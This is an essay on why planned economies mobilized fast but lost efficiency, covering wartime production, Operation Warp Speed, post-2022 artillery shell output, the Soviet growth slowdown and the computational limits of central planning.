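The Soviet Union shifted to war production fastest, which is the best evidence here for the advantage of a planned economy. Its people suffered far more for it than Americans did. Soviet output fell by about a third between 1940 and 1942, largely because Germany had overrun the western part of the country, and the output left for nonmilitary uses fell by roughly 70 percent. The country still built 24,400 tanks and self-propelled guns in 1942, against Germany's 6,200. Harrison points out that poor countries under such attack usually collapse, as Russia had in the First World War. He attributes Soviet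 survival to coercion, leadership, national feeling, planning, a system that stopped farmers from withholding food, and Allied aid. He also calls Soviet administration in the worst period a shambles, and thinks detailed controls mattered less than keeping the economy from breaking apart.

Britain shifted nearly as fast with an elected government. It was small and imported much of its food, but it was rich, had good transport and experienced administrators, and could bring in supplies by sea. Japan's government tried to control the economy closely, but most of the country's increase came in 1944, just before the economy collapsed. Italy, a dictatorship, never got beyond 23 percent.

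Germany was already spending 52 percent of its national income on the war in 1941, though historians long thought that it, too, had mobilized late. In that account, which Harrison himself had favoured in *Resource mobilization for World War II* (1988), party interests and bureaucratic infighting left the economy half-used until 1942 or later. Albert Speer then became armaments minister in February 1942 and reorganized production, and arms output roughly tripled by mid-1944, an increase known as the armaments miracle. But with so much national income already going to the war, Speer couldn't have found much slack in the civilian economy. Harrison places the remaining slack inside the arms industry, which was wasting resources it already had.

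Germany did make many more weapons under Speer, and its output of combat aircraft rose from 8,400 in 1941 to 34,100 in 1944. But his reorganization probably explains only part of the growth. The economic historians Adam Tooze, Jonas Scherner and Jochen Streb have traced much of the increase to earlier causes, such as factories that Germany had begun before he took office and workers who were gaining experience. Speer also measured his progress from early 1942, when output was unusually low. By 1944 Germany was also using more than seven million foreign workers and prisoners of war, most of whom were forced to work.

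The clearest advantage of the dictatorships was an early start. In 1940, when Germany spent 40 percent of its national income on war and had just conquered France, the United States spent 2 percent. Once the Americans began in earnest, they mobilized slightly faster than Germany ever had, but they relied on two oceans and their allies for the time to do it.

### Did the war make factories more efficient?

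Building so quickly was inefficient. Field (2023), in *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, estimates that total factor productivity in American manufacturing fell 3.7 percent a year from 1941 to 1944 and 5.1 percent a year from 1941 to 1945. In 1945, the same labour and capital produced nearly a fifth less than in 1941. *The U.S. Rubber Famine during World War II* attributes the decline mainly to sudden changes in what factories made, and adds that the rubber shortage made it worse.

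Many economists have instead believed that the war taught American firms how to produce. They have good evidence from individual industries. The first Liberty ships, simple standard cargo vessels, took about 230 days to build, but by 1943 the average was closer to 40. Workers cut parts from standard templates, and each yard built the same design repeatedly. Output per hour in aircraft plants also rose strongly in 1943 and 1944.

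Productivity can fall even when workers learn fast. Suppose a car plant makes goods worth 100 and then switches to tanks. With the same workers and machines, it makes tanks worth 50 in the first year and 90 in the third. The workers have learned a great deal but still produce less than they did before the switch. Some of the evidence for learning also measures output per hour, which can rise just because the government has bought each worker better machines.

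Whether the mobilization had lasting economic benefits is harder to settle. Robert Gordon, an economist who studies American growth, credits wartime learning with a lasting rise in productivity. Field replies that knowing how to mass-produce bombers had little use once demand for them fell. His figures show that manufacturing productivity in 1948, when factories were making cars and refrigerators again, was still about 9 percent below its 1941 level. That counts against a large lasting benefit, at least within manufacturing. By that measure, American wartime growth, like growth under the early Soviet plans, came from adding inputs while efficiency fell, though this hardly mattered in a four-year war.

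### Operation Warp Speed

A much smaller emergency programme, Operation Warp Speed, was faster still. The US government announced it in May 2020, aiming to deliver 300 million doses of a Covid-19 vaccine, the first of them by January 2021. Because most vaccine candidates fail, companies normally finish one stage of trials before they pay for the next, and build a production line only when they know the vaccine works. Warp Speed ran these steps at the same time. The government supported six main candidates, two for each of three technologies, and paid during the trials to manufacture doses that it would throw away if the vaccine failed.

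The US government also bought vaccines in advance. In July 2020 it agreed to pay Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses if regulators authorized the vaccine. It gave Moderna money for trials and manufacturing as well. Officials put priority ratings on some of the vaccine makers' supply orders under the Defense Production Act of 1950, which had revived the wartime system. Because there were so few urgent buyers, there was little danger that every order would have priority.

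Pfizer and Moderna both began their final trials on 27 July, and regulators authorized the two vaccines on 11 and 18 December, seven months after the programme began. Officials had talked of vaccinating 20 million people by the end of December, but only about 3 million had received a first dose by then. Americans had received 300 million doses by June 2021. Two of the six candidates, from AstraZeneca and Sanofi, never received American authorization, so it was sensible to support several at once. The programme also relied on years of earlier research into messenger RNA and coronaviruses, which could not have been done in seven months with any amount of money.

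### Artillery shells since 2022

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the US Army set out to raise production of its standard 155-millimetre shell from 14,000 a month to 100,000 by October 2025. The Pentagon's inspector general found that it was making 36,000 a month by March 2026, as quoted in Altman (2026), *New $500M Artillery Shell Plant Failed To Produce Any 155mm Parts*. Other figures are higher but still far short of the target. Minadeo (2025), in *Army's 155mm production rate stalls, 100,000 per month mark delayed*, gave 40,000 for July 2025, and Breaking Defense (2026) reported that an Army official told Congress in February 2026 that the Army could make 56,000.

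Most of the Army's shortfall in 155mm ammunition production was in the steel shell bodies, which other plants fill with explosive. Breaking Defense's *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal* (2026) gives the results by plant.

| Plant | Planned shell bodies per month | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scranton, Pennsylvania | 35,000 | 15,000 |
| Mesquite, Texas | 30,000 | 0 |
| Wilkes-Barre, Pennsylvania | 21,000 | 21,000 |
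| Ingersoll, Ontario | 15,000 | about 10,000 |

General Dynamics ran the Mesquite plant with Turkish machines designed for an older shell made from a different steel. The Army chose them because they were available immediately. ProPublica, which interviewed 36 current and former employees and officials, found that the Army had not required a full demonstration before it committed the money. Congress had waived the usual rules on competitive bidding. Robots caught fire, and the machine meant to stretch the steel often cracked it. Workers hit the presses with sledgehammers to keep them going, but the presses still misshaped nearly every shell. The Army says the plant cost $533 million.

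Warp Speed also paid for production before it knew which vaccines would work, but it spread its money across different technologies and refused any vaccine that failed its trial. The Army bought three production lines of the same unproven design, so at Mesquite it paid to move fast without protecting itself against the design failing.

The effort was also small. Vandiver (2026) reports that the Army spent $4.5 billion on the shells between February 2022 and September 2025, which is less than a hundredth of one percent of American GDP over that period. Carmakers did not stop production to free up steel. In November 2026, the Government Accountability Office found that the Pentagon still had no overall plan linking munitions production and funding to what the forces needed (Peck, 2026, *Pentagon lacks ‘overarching plan’ for munitions production, watchdog warns*). The War Production Board was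 working on that problem within months of Pearl Harbor.

European countries have done better, though their figures mostly measure capacity and come from interested parties. NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, said in August 2025 that Europe could make six times as many shells as two years earlier and would reach 2 million a year by the end of that year, according to Ukrinform's *Europe boosts ammunition output sixfold*. The German company Rheinmetall says it has gone from about 70,000 shells a year to 1.1 million, according to UK Defence Journal. Part of that increase came from buying a Spanish manufacturer. Rheinmetall's new plant at Unterlüß began test production about 15 months after groundbreaking, as Fiorenza reports in *Rheinmetall opens 155 mm artillery shell plant in Unterlüß*. The plant's first shells for Ukraine left in July 2026, according to Grosswald's *European Ammunition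 and Energetics Capacity*, and the company now expects to reach 1.5 million a year across all its plants in 2030 rather than 2027.

### When democracies move fast

The American war economy and Operation Warp Speed each had a single aim that almost everyone accepted. That spared the government the hardest part of planning, which is deciding what millions of people with different wants should get. The government could also measure success, because the Army Air Forces flew the bombers and regulators read the vaccine trial results. A factory could not pass off a bad product for long. Soviet ministries had a weaker check on quality because they counted tractors they did not use themselves.

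Private firms did the work in both programmes and brought skills the government lacked. Chrysler, for example, already knew how to run an assembly line when it started making tanks. Firms expected to go back to ordinary customers, so they had a reason to control their costs and protect their reputations. The wartime controls ended before padded requests and guaranteed profits could become permanent.

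The shell programme had a clear target and private firms to meet it, so those two conditions are not enough for fast mobilization. It lacked wartime levels of funding, competing designs, and an industry ready to convert to shell production. The United States had the largest car industry in the world in 1940, but in 2022, according to ProPublica, one company made all the country's 155-millimetre shell bodies, mainly in a factory about a century old.

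High profits can also bring private firms in quickly without an emergency, as the current rush to build data centres shows, but firms build where customers will pay. Shipyards and ammunition plants with no large civilian market need a government to pay for them in advance. American voters accepted that spending in 1942 because Japan had attacked. A rival that adds factories gradually gives voters no such shock, so an autocracy could gain a lead of several years before a democracy began to mobilize.

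## Why did planned economies lose efficiency after their fast start?

A lead of several years is worth less if the leader's growth then slows, as the Soviet Union's did for three decades. *The rise and decline of the Soviet economy* (Allen 2001) uses estimates of annual growth rates, in percent, by Gur Ofer, an economist who specialized in the Soviet Union. The estimates leave out the 1940s because of the war.

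| Period | Output | Capital | Labour | TFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1928–40 | 5.8 | 9.0 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 1950–60 | 5.7 | 9.5 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 1960–70 | 5.2 | 8.0 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 1970–75 | 3.7 | 7.9 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| 1975–80 | 2.6 | 6.8 | 1.2 | −0.4 |
| 1980–85 | 2.0 | 6.3 | 0.7 | −0.5 |

By the early 1980s the Soviet capital stock was growing three times as fast as output. *Economic Growth and Slowdown* (Harrison 2002) compares three other estimates of growth, which differ in level but all show a decline. Official Soviet statistics show growth falling from 6–8 percent a year in the 1960s to about 3.5 percent in the early 1980s. The CIA's figures fall from nearly 5 percent to under 2, and Khanin's from 4 percent to under 1.

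Some slowing was bound to happen. Harrison argues that Soviet growth in the 1950s was still partly a recovery from the war, and that the economy did not return to its prewar growth path until the 1970s. The fading of this recovery can explain the gentle slowdown up to about 1973, but not the sharper one afterwards, when the Soviet Union stopped gaining on the United States and fell further behind western Europe.

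### Too much capital or too little progress?

The TFP column depends on the simple growth equation, in which a 1 percent rise in capital always adds the same fraction of a percent to output. Martin Weitzman, an American economist, challenged that assumption in 1970. He estimated how easily the Soviet economy could replace labour with capital, using the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which firms raise their capital per worker when labour becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to capital. The simple equation sets it at 1, but Weitzman's estimate was 0.4. A second lathe adds a lot to a workshop's output if it runs by itself, but not if it needs a second machinist whom the workshop can't find.

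Weitzman used the production function

Y = A·[h·K^(−p) + (1 − h)·L^(−p)]^(−1/p)

where the elasticity equals 1/(1 + p). His estimates were h = 0.64 and p = 1.48. Suppose a country starts with one unit of capital per worker and keeps doubling it. With Weitzman's numbers, the first doubling raises output per worker by 43 percent, the second by 21 percent and the third by 9 percent. No amount of capital would quite double the original output. With an elasticity of 1 and the same starting point, every doubling adds 56 percent.

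Easterly and Fischer (1995), in *The Soviet Economic Decline*, repeated the exercise with data up to 1987 and also found a low elasticity. After allowing for investment and education, they ranked Soviet growth from 1960 to 1989 as the worst in the world. Capital had not risen faster relative to output than in Japan or South Korea, so high investment alone could not explain the poor growth. Popov (2006), in *Life Cycle of the Centrally Planned Economy*, sets out their results under both assumptions. These differ somewhat from the results of Ofer, who also counted land among the inputs.

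| Percent a year | Output per worker | Capital per worker | TFP if elasticity is 1 | TFP if elasticity is 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 5.8 | 7.4 | 2.8 | 1.1 |
| 1960s | 3.0 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| 1970s | 2.1 | 5.0 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| 1980–87 | 1.4 | 4.0 | −0.2 | 1.1 |

Both TFP columns use the same data on capital and labor but assume different elasticities of substitution between them. If the elasticity is 1, Soviet efficiency growth collapsed. If it is 0.4, efficiency growth held steady at about 1.1 percent, and output growth slowed because the country ran out of workers for its machines.

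Beare (2008), in *The Soviet Economic Decline Revisited*, found an error in Easterly and Fischer's work. They had let the rate of technical progress differ by decade, but their equation applied each new rate to all the years since 1950. If progress slowed from 3 percent a year to 1 percent in 1960, the equation removed most of the 1950s' gains at once. It could fit the data well only if the rate hardly changed. Saul (2017), in *Low elasticity of substitution or extensive growth?*, gives the corrected results. The elasticity rises to 0.75, and technical progress falls from 2.9 percent a year in the 1950s to 1.35 percent in the 1960s, 0.6 percent in the 1970s and about −0.1 percent in the 1980s, with much wider margins of error.

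In *Reply to Brendan Beare* (2008), Easterly and Fischer accepted the criticism but still found a low elasticity with a modified model. According to Saul, that model also shows productivity growth falling strongly. The low elasticity and the fall in productivity growth probably both contributed to the slowdown. Statistics alone are unlikely to show how much each contributed, because there are only 38 yearly figures and capital per worker rose in nearly all of those years.

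Allen thinks the low elasticity of substitution between machines and workers is an illusion. In 1950 Japan was poorer than the Soviet Union and invested a smaller share of its output. By 1989 both countries invested more than a third, but Japanese output per head was two and a half times the Soviet level. Estimates for Japan and other market economies put the elasticity at 1 or higher. Economists can infer it from the choices of firms in those economies, because these firms look for the cheapest mix of machines and workers. Soviet firms did not, so fitting the same equation to their figures may lead an economist to mistake waste for a technological limit.

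Allen's main example is steel. From 1975 to 1985 the iron and steel industry's capital stock grew 55 percent and its workforce 9 percent, but its output grew only 10 percent. Planners had moved money from building new mills to refitting old ones on crowded sites, where extra capacity cost 55 percent more. They also spent heavily on Siberian coal and oil because the leadership wanted self-sufficiency, while Japan bought its fuel and ore wherever they were cheapest. Over the same decade the coal industry's capital stock grew 62 percent and its output 4 percent.

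Kukić (2023), in *Technical change and the postwar slowdown in Soviet economic growth*, supports part of this account by separating labour efficiency from capital efficiency. Soviet labour efficiency moved towards the American level for most of the postwar period, but capital efficiency fell, mostly in buildings. Kukić suggests that labour shortages and poor investment policy left many buildings unfinished and idle.

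Popov and Allen draw nearly opposite lessons about old plants. Popov argues that planners replaced too little of their ageing equipment. Soviet industry retired 2–3 percent of its capital a year in the 1980s, against 4–5 percent in American manufacturing, and Popov distrusts the official figures that show a large shift to refitting. The two disagree about how the money should have been spent, but in both accounts the factories ended up with more equipment than they could use. Soviet machine-building plants, for example, had 63 workers for every 100 machines.

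### Why managers wasted what they had

Allen believes that Soviet managers largely carried out the plans, but that the plans made no sense. In his steel example, though, managers also contributed to the waste. Planners had no agreed standard for how many workers a refitted mill needed, and managers, with good reason, used the refitting money to build up labour and equipment for future targets.

A manager's bonus depended on meeting an output target, which planners had to set in some unit. In a standard example, glass factories with targets in tons made thick, heavy sheets, while those with targets in square metres made sheets so thin that many broke. Nikita Khrushchev complained in 1959 that factories made the heaviest chandeliers they could because planners measured output by weight.

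Targets in tons or metres were practical for only a few basic goods, so ministries set most targets in roubles, but managers could exploit these too. For example, a clothing factory that did 10 roubles' worth of sewing on each coat would report 30 roubles of output per coat if the cloth cost 20 roubles, and 60 if the cloth cost 50. Factories could also relabel an old product as new and bargain for a higher price. In 1965 the prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, began a reform meant to judge firms by their sales and by the value they added to their materials, but the country was short of nearly everything, so even poor goods usually sold.

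Planned economies penalized firms for doing well, a problem known as the ratchet effect. Harrison describes how firms that beat their targets earned praise and bonuses but then received a harder target in every later plan. A factory that can make 120 tractors and has a target of 100 does best to make about 102. If it makes 120, it earns one good bonus, but its target rises and it will miss it the next year if a single press breaks.

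Soviet managers had little reason to raise efficiency if the authorities would later take back the gains. In 1967 the government let the chemical plant at Shchekino, south of Moscow, keep its wage budget while it cut workers, and share the savings among those who stayed. Over several years the plant cut more than a thousand jobs and greatly raised output. The authorities then changed the terms and took back much of the gain, and managers elsewhere could see that they would be treated the same way.

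The soft budget constraint did more damage as labour ran out. In the 1930s it helped put idle peasants to work, but by the 1970s factories that hired without regard to cost took workers from other factories. Vacancies on the first shift rose from 1 percent of jobs in 1960 to 12 percent in 1985. The state also tended to respond to persistent losses with new investment, which rewarded bad management.

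Kornai, who had studied planning in his native Hungary, used the soft budget constraint to explain chronic shortage. A firm that expects the state to cover its losses orders as much steel as it can get. When every firm does this, steel is short no matter how much the mills produce. Because customers take whatever arrives, the mills have little reason to improve quality. Households, unlike firms, had to live within their wages, and they spent time queuing for goods.

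Soviet energy use shows how hard it was to economize in a planned economy. In 1980 the Soviet Union used 0.95 tonnes of oil equivalent for every $1,000 of GDP, almost twice the average of 0.50 for the rich OECD countries. By 1988 the OECD average had fallen to 0.41, while the Soviet figure had risen to 0.99. The government had called for conservation since the 1970s and tried raising prices, but higher prices gave little incentive to factories that expected subsidies. Most factories, farms and homes had no meters, so nobody knew which of them were wasting energy.

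Shortages encouraged hoarding, because managers who could not rely on next month's delivery wanted a stockpile and spare workers. American wartime agencies padded their requests for aluminium within months, and Soviet managers had decades to refine the practice. By the 1980s, Soviet machine-building had 2.5 times as many machines as American machine-building, and each ran for about half as many hours. Keeping spare machines made sense for each manager, but the combined hoarding made the shortages worse.

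Joseph Berliner, an American economist who studied Soviet factories, explained that managers avoided new products because switching to a new model stopped the production line for a while, which put their bonus for the year at risk. Planners also set prices that gave most of the benefit of a better product to its users. Separate institutes did most of the research and had little contact with the factories. Moving researchers into the factories did not necessarily help. Glavneftemash, which made two thirds of the country's oilfield equipment, put its research facilities to work on current orders when the government demanded more drilling rigs.

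Not all Soviet factories were so cautious. Allen cites the cement industry, where engineers experimented at the plants and improved the kilns and chimneys. He also notes, as Easterly and Fischer had before him, that managers faced much the same incentives in the 1950s, when growth was fast, so those incentives can't by themselves explain an abrupt drop around 1970. The end of spare labour is probably part of the answer, because overmanning did little harm until then.

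### The rising cost of obedience

Enforcing orders may also have come to take more resources. Harrison (2004), in *The Fundamental Problem of Command*, starts from the fact that anyone who receives an order and the means to carry it out is tempted to shirk or steal. Harrison (2002), in *Coercion, Compliance, and the Collapse of the Soviet Command Economy*, models this problem as a game between a dictator and producers.

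Producers work hard if the reward, r, plus the punishment they avoid, p, is worth more than the effort, e. The dictator gains if the extra output, f, plus the theft prevented, s, exceeds the cost of monitoring, m, plus the reward. A reward that satisfies both sides must therefore meet the condition

e − p < r < f + s − m

Suppose hard work costs producers 8 and the punishment for shirking costs them 5. They will work hard only if the reward is above 3. If hard work adds 10 to output, and monitoring prevents theft of 4 but costs 3, the dictator gains only if the reward is below 11. Any reward between 3 and 11 would therefore work. If punishment then softens to 1, the cost of effort rises to 9 and the cost of monitoring rises to 7, the reward must be above 8 and below 7. No reward meets both conditions, so the dictator can no longer get hard work from producers.

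Harrison thinks the Soviet Union moved in that direction. Stalin's successors closed most of the labour camps and stopped treating absence from work as a crime. By the late 1940s, the laws against absence were so harsh that loyal officials had begun refusing to enforce them. Imprisonment also wasted more skill as workers became better educated, because camps made little use of an engineer's training. Meanwhile, factories made a wider range of goods, which were harder to check.

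The evidence on monitoring costs is indirect. Official administration stayed at about 2 percent of public employment for decades. The Communist Party, whose members did much of the checking inside workplaces, grew from under 1 percent of adults in the early 1920s to 9 percent in the late 1980s, but many people joined to advance their careers. More inspectors did not guarantee honest reports. Zhuravskaya and colleagues survey research on military inspectors who worked inside Soviet arms factories. The army could not reject everything a factory made, so the inspectors agreed to overstate the number of weapons in return for better weapons.

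Harrison designed the model to explain the sudden collapse after the strikes of 1989, when Soviet incomes fell by a third in four years. The model is less useful for explaining the long slowdown before the collapse, when output was still growing.

### Four kinds of failure

These failures had different causes, and AI would help more with some than with others. *Calculation* is the planner's task of working out a consistent plan, and *knowledge* is the task of gathering the facts for it. *Incentives* matter when people have the facts but gain from hiding or ignoring them. *Political commitment* is the rulers' willingness to keep a promise or accept a painful result, such as closing a factory.

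| Failure | Main problem | What the system lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Late or inconsistent plans | Calculation | A quick way to balance thousands of products |
| Distorted products | Incentives, knowledge | A measure of usefulness that managers could not exploit |
| Ratchet effect | Incentives, political commitment | A believable promise not to raise targets |
| Soft budgets and shortage | Political commitment | Willingness to let firms fail |
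| Hoarding | Incentives, calculation | Reliable deliveries and a price for idle stock |
| Few new products | Incentives, knowledge | A reward for taking risks, and contact with users |
| Costly enforcement | Incentives | Cheap, honest checking |
| Wasteful mines and mills | Political commitment, knowledge | Leaders willing to import, and standards for judging projects |

Calculating the plans was a serious problem. Zhuravskaya and colleagues report that comprehensive final plans often came late or not at all, and that the plans for different industries did not always fit together. Soviet scientists later hoped to fix this with a national computer network. But calculation is the main problem in only one row of the table and part of the problem in another. The government, for example, kept paying firms that it knew were losing money.

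Some of these failures also make others worse. A bad plan makes deliveries unreliable, which gives managers a reason to hoard, and their hidden stocks make the figures for the next plan wrong. Better calculation could therefore reduce hoarding a little, but the ratchet effect would still give managers a reason to hide what they had.

### Does central direction fail at the frontier?

Carl Benedikt Frey, an economic historian at Oxford, offers a more general explanation in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise* (2025). He argues that central planners can manage standardized production but struggle when technology is uncertain. Copying works while a country is catching up, but at the frontier nobody knows which design will succeed, so a country needs many people trying different things, most of which will fail. Frey contrasts Silicon Valley with Zelenograd, the Soviet microelectronics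 city near Moscow, where the state controlled innovation from the centre.

Frey extends the argument to market economies with close coordination between government and business. Japanese car workers were 17 percent more productive than American ones by 1980, and about two thirds of Japanese research went into improving production processes. Japan then stalled when the most important innovations moved to software. He sees a similar pattern in France and Italy and a similar risk in China's recent recentralization. These comparisons are suggestive, but Japan also had a financial crash and an ageing population, so its slowdown is weak evidence about the effects of coordination.

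The Soviet record by industry only partly fits the argument. In Allen's figures, total factor productivity from 1975 to 1985 fell 24 percent in coal, 21 percent in oil and 12 percent in iron and steel, but rose 12 percent in chemicals. The three that declined were old industries whose best methods the Soviet Union could have copied, so uncertainty about technology can't explain the fall in coal mining.

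Rockets and nuclear weapons are harder to explain as catch-up, because the Soviet Union reached the technological frontier in both. Its first atomic bomb, in 1949, was largely a copy of an American design supplied by spies, but its physicists worked out their own hydrogen bomb. In 1957 its engineers launched the first intercontinental missile and then the first satellite, and in 1961 they put the first person in orbit. The United States also used central direction for the Manhattan Project and the Moon landing.

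Frey's claim is therefore too broad. The Soviet state was the customer for its rockets, and a launch showed whether a design worked. The state gave the programme the best engineers and priority for materials. It also let rival design bureaus under Sergei Korolev, Mikhail Yangel and Vladimir Chelomei compete, so the programme had some of the variety that Frey considers essential. The rivalry also hurt the Moon programme by splitting its money among the bureaus, and Korolev's N1 rocket failed on all four of its launches.

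Computers were different because their value depended on the uses thousands of buyers found for them, and no single test could show which machine was best. In the late 1960s the Soviet government based its main line of computers on IBM's System/360, which meant it would follow IBM a few years behind.

The military successes also drew engineers away from the rest of the economy. Military spending rose from 12 percent of GDP in the late 1960s to 16 percent in the early 1980s, and the defence ministries took most of the increase in research staff in the decade before 1985. Allen calculates that if this diversion caused the whole fall in productivity growth, it explains more than half of the slowdown. That is an upper limit, since the mines and steel mills had other troubles. But civilian industry clearly suffered. When the country needed large compressors to pump Siberian gas to Europe, the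 civilian factory Nevskii Zavod never made a reliable 25-megawatt model. The most successful large Soviet compressor used a converted jet engine from the aviation ministry.

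## How much of planning is calculation that computers can now do?

Arithmetic was part of the reason some Soviet plans came late or did not fit together. For each important product, Gosplan, the state planning committee, drew up a material balance, which compared the expected supply (new output, stocks and imports) with the needs of factories, building sites, shops, the army and foreign buyers. If needs exceeded supply, officials could raise the output target, give users less, or order factories to use less of the product per unit of output.

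Raising one target meant revising the sheets for other products. More steel took more coal, and more coal took more steel for rails and mining machinery, so officials had to revise the steel sheet again. Gosplan balanced as many as 2,000 products with paper and desk calculators, and it seldom had time to follow a change through more than a round or two.

### The algebra behind the balances

Wassily Leontief, a Russian-born economist at Harvard, put this bookkeeping into equations in the 1930s. He used an input-output table, which records how much each industry uses of every other industry's product. The equation is

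x = Ax + d

where x is the list of total outputs, d is the list of goods for final use, and A holds the recipes, meaning the inputs that go into one unit of each product. Ax is then everything that industries use up in producing x.

Suppose a tonne of steel takes 0.2 tonnes of steel and 0.5 tonnes of coal, and a tonne of coal takes 0.1 tonnes of each. The planners want 100 tonnes of steel for final use. With s for steel and c for coal, the equations are

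s = 0.2s + 0.1c + 100

c = 0.5s + 0.1c

The coal equation gives c = 0.556s. Putting that into the steel equation gives 0.744s = 100, so the country must make about 134 tonnes of steel and 75 of coal. Officials working on paper would reach these totals in rounds, each time working out what the previous round's targets would use up.

| Round | Steel target | Coal target |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 0 |
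| 1 | 120 | 50 |
| 2 | 129 | 65 |
| 3 | 132.3 | 71 |
| 4 | 133.6 | 73.3 |
| Exact answer | 134.3 | 74.6 |

If the office runs out of time after two rounds, it orders 129 tonnes of steel and 65 of coal. Making both would take 71 tonnes of coal, 6 more than the office ordered. The mines use 6.5 tonnes themselves and send the mills 58.5, which is enough for 117 tonnes of steel. After the mills and mines take the steel they need, 87 tonnes remain for customers, 13 percent less than they were meant to get, even though every manager told the truth and worked hard.

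Each round closes a little over 60 percent of the remaining gap, so seven rounds bring both targets to within a tenth of a tonne. Computers now do this almost instantly. *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning* (Samothrakis, 2020) used the same repeated rounds and found it trivial to plan 50,000 industrial goods and 5,000 final goods on ordinary hardware. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) balanced 2,600 sectors in 0.008 seconds. Both calculations assume that the planner already has the right recipes.

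### Choosing the best plan

The equation x = Ax + d takes the list of final goods as given and allows one recipe per product, but real planners have to choose both the goods and the recipes. Leonid Kantorovich, a Leningrad mathematician, ran into this problem in the late 1930s, when engineers at a plywood factory asked him how to get the largest output of a given mix of plywood from machines that worked at different speeds. According to Noema's *Planning An Eco-Socialist Utopia*, the classical method would have required solving more than a million equations. Kantorovich instead invented linear programming, for which he shared the 1975 Nobel Prize in economics.

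A linear program finds the outputs y that make v·y as large as possible while Cy ≤ b. Here v is the value planners put on a unit of each product, C is the amount of each resource needed to make a unit of each product, and b is how much of each resource is available. Suppose a factory has 100 tonnes of steel and 70 days of machine time. A tractor takes 2 tonnes and 1 day, and a truck takes 1 tonne and 1 day. The planners value a tractor at 5 and a truck at 3. Making only tractors would use up the steel after 50, for a value of 250, and making only trucks would use up the machine time after 70, for a value of 210. The best plan is 30 tractors and 40 trucks, which uses all the steel and machine time and is worth 270.

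With one more tonne of steel, the factory could make 31 tractors and 39 trucks, worth 272. The extra tonne adds 2, which economists call the shadow price of steel. An extra day of machine time adds 1, so its shadow price is 1. A manager who knows these two numbers can judge whether a new product is worth making without seeing the rest of the plan. A van that takes 1 tonne of steel and 2 days of machine time uses resources worth 4, so the factory should make it only if the planners value it above 4.

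Kantorovich's followers hoped to run the Soviet economy with such prices, and they had some success in single industries. In steel, about 60,000 customers ordered 10,000 kinds of product from about 500 producers, according to *Optimizing things in the USSR* (2016). Even then, the arithmetic was not always the slow part. A researcher quoted in the same source complained of spending 90 percent of the time cleaning data and 10 percent on modelling.

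Somebody also has to supply the 5 and the 3. A private firm can use its selling prices, but a planner for the whole country sets those prices. Kantorovich often avoided the difficulty by maximizing output of a fixed mix of goods, but then somebody has to choose the mix.

### Would a whole economy take a thousand years?

*In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012), by the Carnegie Mellon statistician Cosma Shalizi, estimates the computing time for a national plan. The economist Alec Nove had counted 12 million distinct products in the Soviet Union. The plan must treat the same coat in Smolensk and in Moscow as two different goods, because a coat in Smolensk is no use to a customer in Moscow. With only 1,000 locations, the plan has 12 billion variables.

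The best guarantee Shalizi could find for a general linear-programming method was that its running time grows roughly as n^3.5, where n is the number of variables. A good program on a desktop computer could solve a problem with 12 million variables in a few minutes, and Shalizi generously assumed one second. A national plan with 1,000 times as many variables would then take about 30 billion times as long, or about a thousand years. Accepting a rougher plan saves little time, and computing only the shadow prices is as hard as computing the whole plan.

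Paul Cockshott, a Scottish computer scientist, had argued since around 1990, later with the economist Allin Cottrell, that computers made detailed planning feasible. He replied in the comments on *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* that Shalizi had ignored how much of the input-output table is empty. An entry is empty when one product isn't used to make another, and P2P Foundation's *Labour Algorithms* gives the example that nobody uses yoghurt to make steel. Cockshott's *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning* (1990) had described a method that skips the empty entries. Its running time grows as kN log N, where N is the number of products and k the number of rounds. For 12 billion products and 30 rounds, that is roughly 10 trillion steps, or a few minutes on a good desktop computer if it can fetch the data fast enough.

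But Cockshott and Shalizi were solving different problems. As Shalizi (2012) answered in *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer*, Cockshott's method adds up the inputs for a plan whose final goods and production methods somebody has already chosen. A planner looking for the best plan would have to repeat that calculation many times. Shalizi is right, and Cockshott's later work addressed this harder problem. He found that a standard linear-programming package became too slow on detailed plans, while his own approximate method worked far better. His original method still matters, because unfinished calculations of this kind were one source of Soviet shortages.

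A better algorithm can matter more than a faster computer. The economist Lucas Engelhardt calculated in 2013 that dividing 80,000 goods among 6 billion people to maximize their total satisfaction would take the world's 500 fastest supercomputers 10^19 years. Cottrell (2021), in *Critique of Engelhardt on planning*, wrote a faster algorithm, tested it on a smaller version of the problem and estimated that the full version would take about five minutes on a single supercomputer. Cottrell also called the problem imaginary, since no planner could know everyone's tastes. The problem is unusually easy, because a computer can divide up each good separately. Production is harder to split up because nearly every industry competes for the same workers and electricity.

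Faster hardware has weakened Shalizi's estimate. Commenters on the essay objected that nobody would plan a country on a desktop. A good desktop in 2012 did about 10^11 operations a second, and the fastest supercomputers now do more than 10^18. If a program could use all that speed, his thousand-year estimate would fall to under an hour. If the starting problem took three minutes rather than one second, the whole plan would take about a week. Shalizi doubted that a program could use all the speed, because thousands of processors working on one interconnected problem must often wait for each other's results.

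Linear-programming methods have improved even more than hardware. The mathematician Martin Grötschel found that a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003. Faster machines accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. Since then, Google's PDLP and similar solvers have replaced the slowest step of older methods with simple multiplications that many processors can share. They have solved problems with billions of non-zero entries in the table, though usually less precisely. A plan with 12 billion products and 30 inputs for each would still be much larger, with 360 billion entries.

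A planner can also reduce the computation by splitting the problem up. *Red Plenty Coda*, a 2012 reply in the Crooked Timber debate, suggested planning a million products in two stages, first dividing resources among 1,000 industries and then planning 1,000 products within each. On Shalizi's formula, these 1,001 small problems take about 30 million times less computation than one large problem. The result is only approximate, because an industry's needs depend on which of its products it makes. Shalizi notes that the separate solvers start to look like firms, and that the mismatches between them look like the disorder of a market.

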